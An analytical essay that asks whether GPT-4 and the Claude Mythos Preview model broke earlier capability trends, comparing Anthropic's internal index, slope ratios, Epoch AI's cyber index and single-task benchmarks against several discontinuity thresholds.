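Researchers who described GPT-4 as a qualitative change mostly cited other evidence. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a Microsoft paper on an early version, argued that GPT-4 was more generally intelligent than previous AI models. But it placed GPT-4 in a new cohort with ChatGPT and PaLM, so even this claim doesn't single out one release. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* says GPT-4 was perhaps more significant to insiders than ChatGPT, because GPT-3.5 had been little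 more than a proof of concept, while companies such as Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley built GPT-4 into their products. People care about usefulness, but nobody had a series of earlier values for it. It can also jump while underlying progress is steady, as the speed of crossing the Atlantic did. OpenAI said the difference from GPT-3.5 could be subtle in casual conversation and showed only once a task was complex enough.

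### How much of a verdict is possible

The scores are enough to reject a discontinuity of many years on the three benchmarks with a usable trend. They also support a lead of roughly half a year to a year on MMLU, measured against either the earlier records or an independent forecast. Beyond that, whether GPT-4 broke the trend depends on which earlier systems count as the record. Compared with the best systems built for each benchmark, GPT-4 was ahead on general knowledge and behind on programming. The case for a wider break rests on comparing models that receive only a prompt, where GPT-4 led the best outside model by much larger margins of 33 points on GSM8K and 41 on HumanEval.

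That comparison may be more relevant for a general-purpose product, because a customer doesn't want to build a separate system for each kind of question. Converting those margins into months would require dated scores for prompted models since 2020, all measured under the same test conditions. Running openly available models from 2020 to 2022 on the same seven benchmarks could still produce part of that series.

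## Claude Mythos Preview under each rule

There are too few scores from models before GPT-4 to say firmly whether it broke the trend. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is easier to judge because several trends lead up to it and Anthropic checked one of them for a break before the announcement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a striking leap over Claude Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks.

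One reason Anthropic measured the trend is that its safety rules set a threshold for AI that could compress two years of AI progress into one, for instance by taking over researchers' work. A steady trend is enough to rule this out, because AI can't have sped up progress if overall progress has not sped up. If the trend bends upward, Anthropic has to find the cause, since it may not be AI.

### Anthropic's index and the slope ratio

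Anthropic computes a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index called the Anthropic ECI (AECI). The data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's internal ones. Only a few models and benchmarks link the public data to the internal data, so Anthropic warns against comparing its scores with the public ones.

The test for a bend has three steps:

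1. Take each Claude model's best-scoring configuration, and keep only the models that set a new record on the index.
2. Choose an earlier release as the breakpoint. Fit one straight line to the records before it and another to the records after it.
3. Divide the later slope by the earlier one. A slope ratio of one means that the pace did not change.

Anthropic used each of the three releases before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint, and the ratio came out between 1.86 and 4.3.

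A lead over the old trend is easier to interpret than a ratio of slopes. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, nine days after Mythos Preview, it fitted a single line to the eight records up to Opus 4.6. The line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it, equal to about five months of progress. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above it, which is less than one month of progress and within the trend's error.

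The lead also accounts for most of the range in the ratios. Suppose the model at the breakpoint lay on the old line, which rises by s points a year, and the new model arrives T years later and L points above the line. Then

slope ratio = 1 + L ÷ (s × T)

With L = 5.8 and s = 13.6, the ratio is about 3.6 if the breakpoint is Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, and about 2.2 if it is Opus 4.5, released about four and a half months before. The same lead looks like a larger acceleration when the breakpoint is more recent. Anthropic's own values, 4.28 and 1.86, are further apart because the earlier models did not lie exactly on the line. If later models keep the lead but progress returns to its old pace, the ratio falls to about 1.4 a year after the breakpoint and 1.2 after two years.

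### How firm the lead is

Anthropic computes its error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and taking the middle 95% of the results. In June this gave an interval of 156.2 to 162.8 around Mythos Preview's score of 158.9. The old trend line predicted roughly 153 for the model's release date.

The interval is probably too narrow. Each random subset shares most of its benchmarks with the full set, so the results vary less than they would with new benchmarks. For a plain average, they vary only half as much. If the same is true of the index and Anthropic did not correct for it, the interval should extend down to between 153 and 154, almost to the old line.

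Resampling also cannot test whether the whole collection of benchmarks is unusual. Anthropic used the benchmarks it regularly tracks and acknowledged that this mix has a selection effect. Another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Most of the benchmarks are too easy for the model, so only a few determine its score.

When Anthropic left out families of benchmarks and groups of models, the upward bend remained, but its size varied significantly. Anthropic published no figures from its walk-forward test. Outsiders can't easily repeat these checks because Anthropic released the scores only as a chart. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by abstatisticalconsulting, uses values that a statistical consultant had to extract from the plot.

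Anthropic concluded that AI assistance had not caused the bend. It interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, and they credited human research and said the models of the time had helped little. In a survey, technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would speed up progress by less than a factor of two, because research also needs computing power, and that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic keeps the details secret, so outsiders largely have to trust its account. If Anthropic is right about the cause, we would expect a single step up, because a particular research advance raises the level once.

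### Whether the bend lasted

Later Claude models are a better test of the bend than any further analysis of Mythos Preview. These are their scores on Anthropic's index:

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Benchmarks behind the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 154.1 | – | 11 |
| Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | – | 11 |
| Mythos Preview, on the same 11 benchmarks | 158.3 | – | 11 |
| Mythos Preview, June edition | 158.9 | 156.2–162.8 | – |
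| Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3–165.4 | 67 |
| Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0–167.3 | 40 |

The slope ratio uses only record scores, so it excludes Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which scored below Mythos Preview. Anthropic scored Opus 4.8 on 11 benchmarks instead of the 25 it had used at earlier launches, and reran the comparison models on the same 11.

Mythos 5 set a new record in June 2026, scoring 2.4 points more than Mythos Preview. At the old pace, scores would have risen 2.3 points in the nine weeks between the two releases. Anthropic therefore described the trend as the one it had seen since Claude 3 Opus, shifted up by the jump at Mythos Preview. METR similarly found that Mythos 5's results on 38 of its hardest software tasks were consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, although it could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

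The evidence against a lasting acceleration is weaker than the close match suggests. At 67.4 points a year, the steepest slope Anthropic had estimated in April, the index would have risen by almost 12 points between the two models, which the June scores make very unlikely. At 28.8 points a year, the slope with the break at Opus 4.5, it would have risen by five points. The difference between a rise of 2.4 points and a rise of five is smaller than the margin of error on either score. Anthropic gave no new slope ratio with Mythos 5. By the formula above, the ratio measured from Opus 4.6 should have fallen from 3.6 to about 2.3 if Mythos 5 kept the same lead.

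Opus 5, released in July, is harder to interpret. It has the highest score of all, but Anthropic left it out of the slope ratio and described it as statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5. Yet Anthropic counted Mythos 5 as a new record, even though its score also overlaps with Mythos Preview's. Including Opus 5 would have made recent progress look only slightly slower, because it gained 0.8 points in about six weeks, less than the 1.7 that the old pace would have added.

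Mythos Preview belongs to a bigger class of model than Opus. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Opus 4.7 was almost exactly on the old line and took this as further evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead because of its extra size. On that view, the Opus models should have stayed on the line, but Opus 5 is the first of them to score above it. It scored eight points higher than Opus 4.7 did a little over three months earlier. That is more than twice the old pace, though the two scores come from different editions of the index and different sets of benchmarks.

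Whether progress sped up depends on which models we compare. From Mythos Preview to Opus 5, the record rose by 3.2 points in three and a half months, slightly less than expected at the old pace. Within the Opus class, progress clearly sped up between April and July. Anthropic called the evidence inconclusive and didn't interpret Opus 5 as a further change of slope. METR's later estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup also covers unreleased models and supports a lasting acceleration.

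### Epoch AI's cyber index

Mythos Preview was further ahead of trend on hacking benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, using a modified version of the method behind the general ECI. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of a straight line through progress since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

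Both intervals exclude zero, so both models were probably ahead of trend. The intervals overlap, but this doesn't mean the models may be equally good, because both leads are measured from the same trend line and an error in the line would move them in the same direction.

The result also depends on which version of Mythos Preview evaluators tested. Some had an early checkpoint, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Someone who only had scores for the early checkpoint would have reported a lead of about three months instead of seven, which explains part of the early scepticism about the model.

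Many of the benchmarks first used to compare the two models were also close to saturated. Mythos Preview was at or near the maximum on both Cybench and CyberGym, a larger set of security tasks, so neither could measure how far ahead it was. Much of the measured lead comes from big gains on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two harder benchmarks that came out later, and on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks and Anthropic's SCONE-Bench. A fair comparison needed harder tests, but researchers wrote some of them when older models were already doing badly, which tends to favour the newest model.

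Epoch AI also treated 65% as the maximum score on ExploitGym, because its developers estimated that only 60 to 70% of the tasks were solvable. The results stayed much the same for any maximum of at least 50%, so this choice matters less than the choice of benchmarks. The index mostly covers the ability to exploit known flaws. Epoch AI drew no equally strong conclusion about finding new ones, because it had no unsaturated benchmark for that.

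Anthropic's later models brought smaller gains than Mythos Preview did. Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks, and Anthropic reports that the Mythos 5.1 generation meets or exceeds Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. This looks more like a one-time jump than a new, steeper trend, but nobody appears to have plotted the later models by release date.

### Looking for jumps on single tests

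Anthropic does not publish scores for most of the benchmarks in its index, so outsiders can't calculate how the model's leads are spread across them. The April system card does, however, give scores on six research tasks for Mythos Preview and the two Opus models before it. Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025, 2.4 months before Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview followed two months after that. This is enough to apply the years-of-progress formula, at least mechanically:

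| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Months early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a computing kernel | 252× | 190× | 399× | no earlier progress |
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 | no earlier progress |
| Speeding up language-model training | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× | 0.5 |
| Training a controller for a four-legged robot | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 14 |
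| Writing a compiler | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% | no earlier progress |
| Internal test suite | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.650 | 9 |

Under the one-metric rule with a six-month threshold, Mythos Preview broke the trend on the robot task and the internal suite. I would not trust either result, because the earlier rate comes from a single ten-week gap in which scores barely moved, so even a normal gain looks enormous. On three of the tasks, Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, so there is no earlier rate of improvement to compare against. Mythos Preview's record on the kernel task is also doubtful, because Opus 4.6 reached 427× with an experimental scaffold (the software that runs the model through the task), which is more than Mythos Preview reached with the standard one.

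Only the language-model training task has a longer series. Anthropic found that virtual machines with different processors had distorted the earlier results, so in June it reran ten models on identical hardware. In the rerun, Opus 4.5 scored 16.5×, Opus 4.6 30.8× and Mythos Preview 60.8×. With these scores, the same calculation puts Mythos Preview three months early instead of half a month.

Speedups multiply, so a logarithmic scale makes more sense here. The best speedup grew ninefold, from 3.95× to 35.5×, between Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, doubling about every 2.8 months. Mythos Preview raised it by another factor of 1.7 a little more than a month and a half later. That is 2.2 months of progress at the earlier rate, so Mythos Preview was only two or three weeks ahead of the trend on the test with the most history.

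### Why the results differ

Like Marcus, the author Ramez Naam saw little out of the ordinary on the public Epoch Capabilities Index. He used a Claude model to convert Anthropic's scores to the public scale and got a less impressive result than Anthropic had. His conversion may contain errors, since at least one older model's converted score does not match its published one.

| Measure | Trend for comparison | Lead of Mythos Preview |
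|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's cyber index | cyber progress since early 2025 | 7 months (3–13) |
| Anthropic's index | Anthropic's own records up to Opus 4.6 | 5 months |
| Speedup of language-model training | Anthropic's own records since May 2025 | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Public ECI | the whole field | near trend |

The public index and Anthropic's differ partly because Anthropic measured Mythos Preview against the trend of its own earlier models, which had been lagging behind the field. Both scales set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. They don't match elsewhere, but if they did, Mythos Preview's 158.9 would have been almost level with the public record of 158.55, which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had set some weeks before. Mythos Preview would then have been about on the field's trend and five months ahead of Anthropic's.

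Mowshowitz prefers comparing Claude models with each other, which is the better choice for judging whether Anthropic's own research has sped up. Comparing a model with the field's record is more informative for a government or a customer that has access to every developer's models.

The choice of benchmarks also matters. Anthropic's internal collection may give more weight to the skills Anthropic tests and trains for, which would put its models further ahead than a public collection does. A cyber index covers one domain in which the model was especially strong, while a general index mixes that domain with others where progress was ordinary. The results of seven months, five months and none can therefore all be correct.

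### Does a ten-year threshold suit language models?

By AI Impacts' definition, Mythos Preview was not discontinuous on any of these measures. Even the upper end of Epoch AI's interval, 13 months, is about a ninth of the ten-year threshold. To reach that threshold on Anthropic's index, a model would have to score 136 points above the old trend line. The index rose by only 29 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Mythos Preview in April 2026.

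AI Impacts wanted to learn whether a technology can arrive so early that plans based on past progress are useless. Its threshold is useful for that question, even though no plausible release could meet it. Mythos Preview did not arrive that early, since someone who extended the old trend line would have been wrong by only months. But the threshold can't identify which releases matter.

In AI, a lead of several months can have practical effects. Google took about three and a half months to pass two of OpenAI's records on the public index, less than a lead of five or seven months. Epoch AI also expects that if models like Mythos became widely available, companies would have to fix security flaws much faster than they do now. A company that had planned for this to happen a year later would have had too little time to prepare.

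One alternative is to set a threshold in months before the release. Noise would often trigger a three-month threshold, because the error bars on Anthropic's index extend roughly three to four points either side of a score, or about three months of progress. Anthropic's policy suggests an upper figure of 12 months, which is how far ahead of the old line the newest model would be after a year of progress at twice the old pace.

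| Threshold | Anthropic's index (5 months) | Epoch AI's cyber index (7 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | yes | yes |
| 6 months | no | yes |
| 12 months | no | no |
| 10 years | no | no |

Six months is probably the most useful of these thresholds, because it is above the measurement error and short enough to affect decisions. Mythos Preview falls one month short of it on the general index and passes it by one month on the cyber index. Both margins are smaller than the measurement uncertainty.
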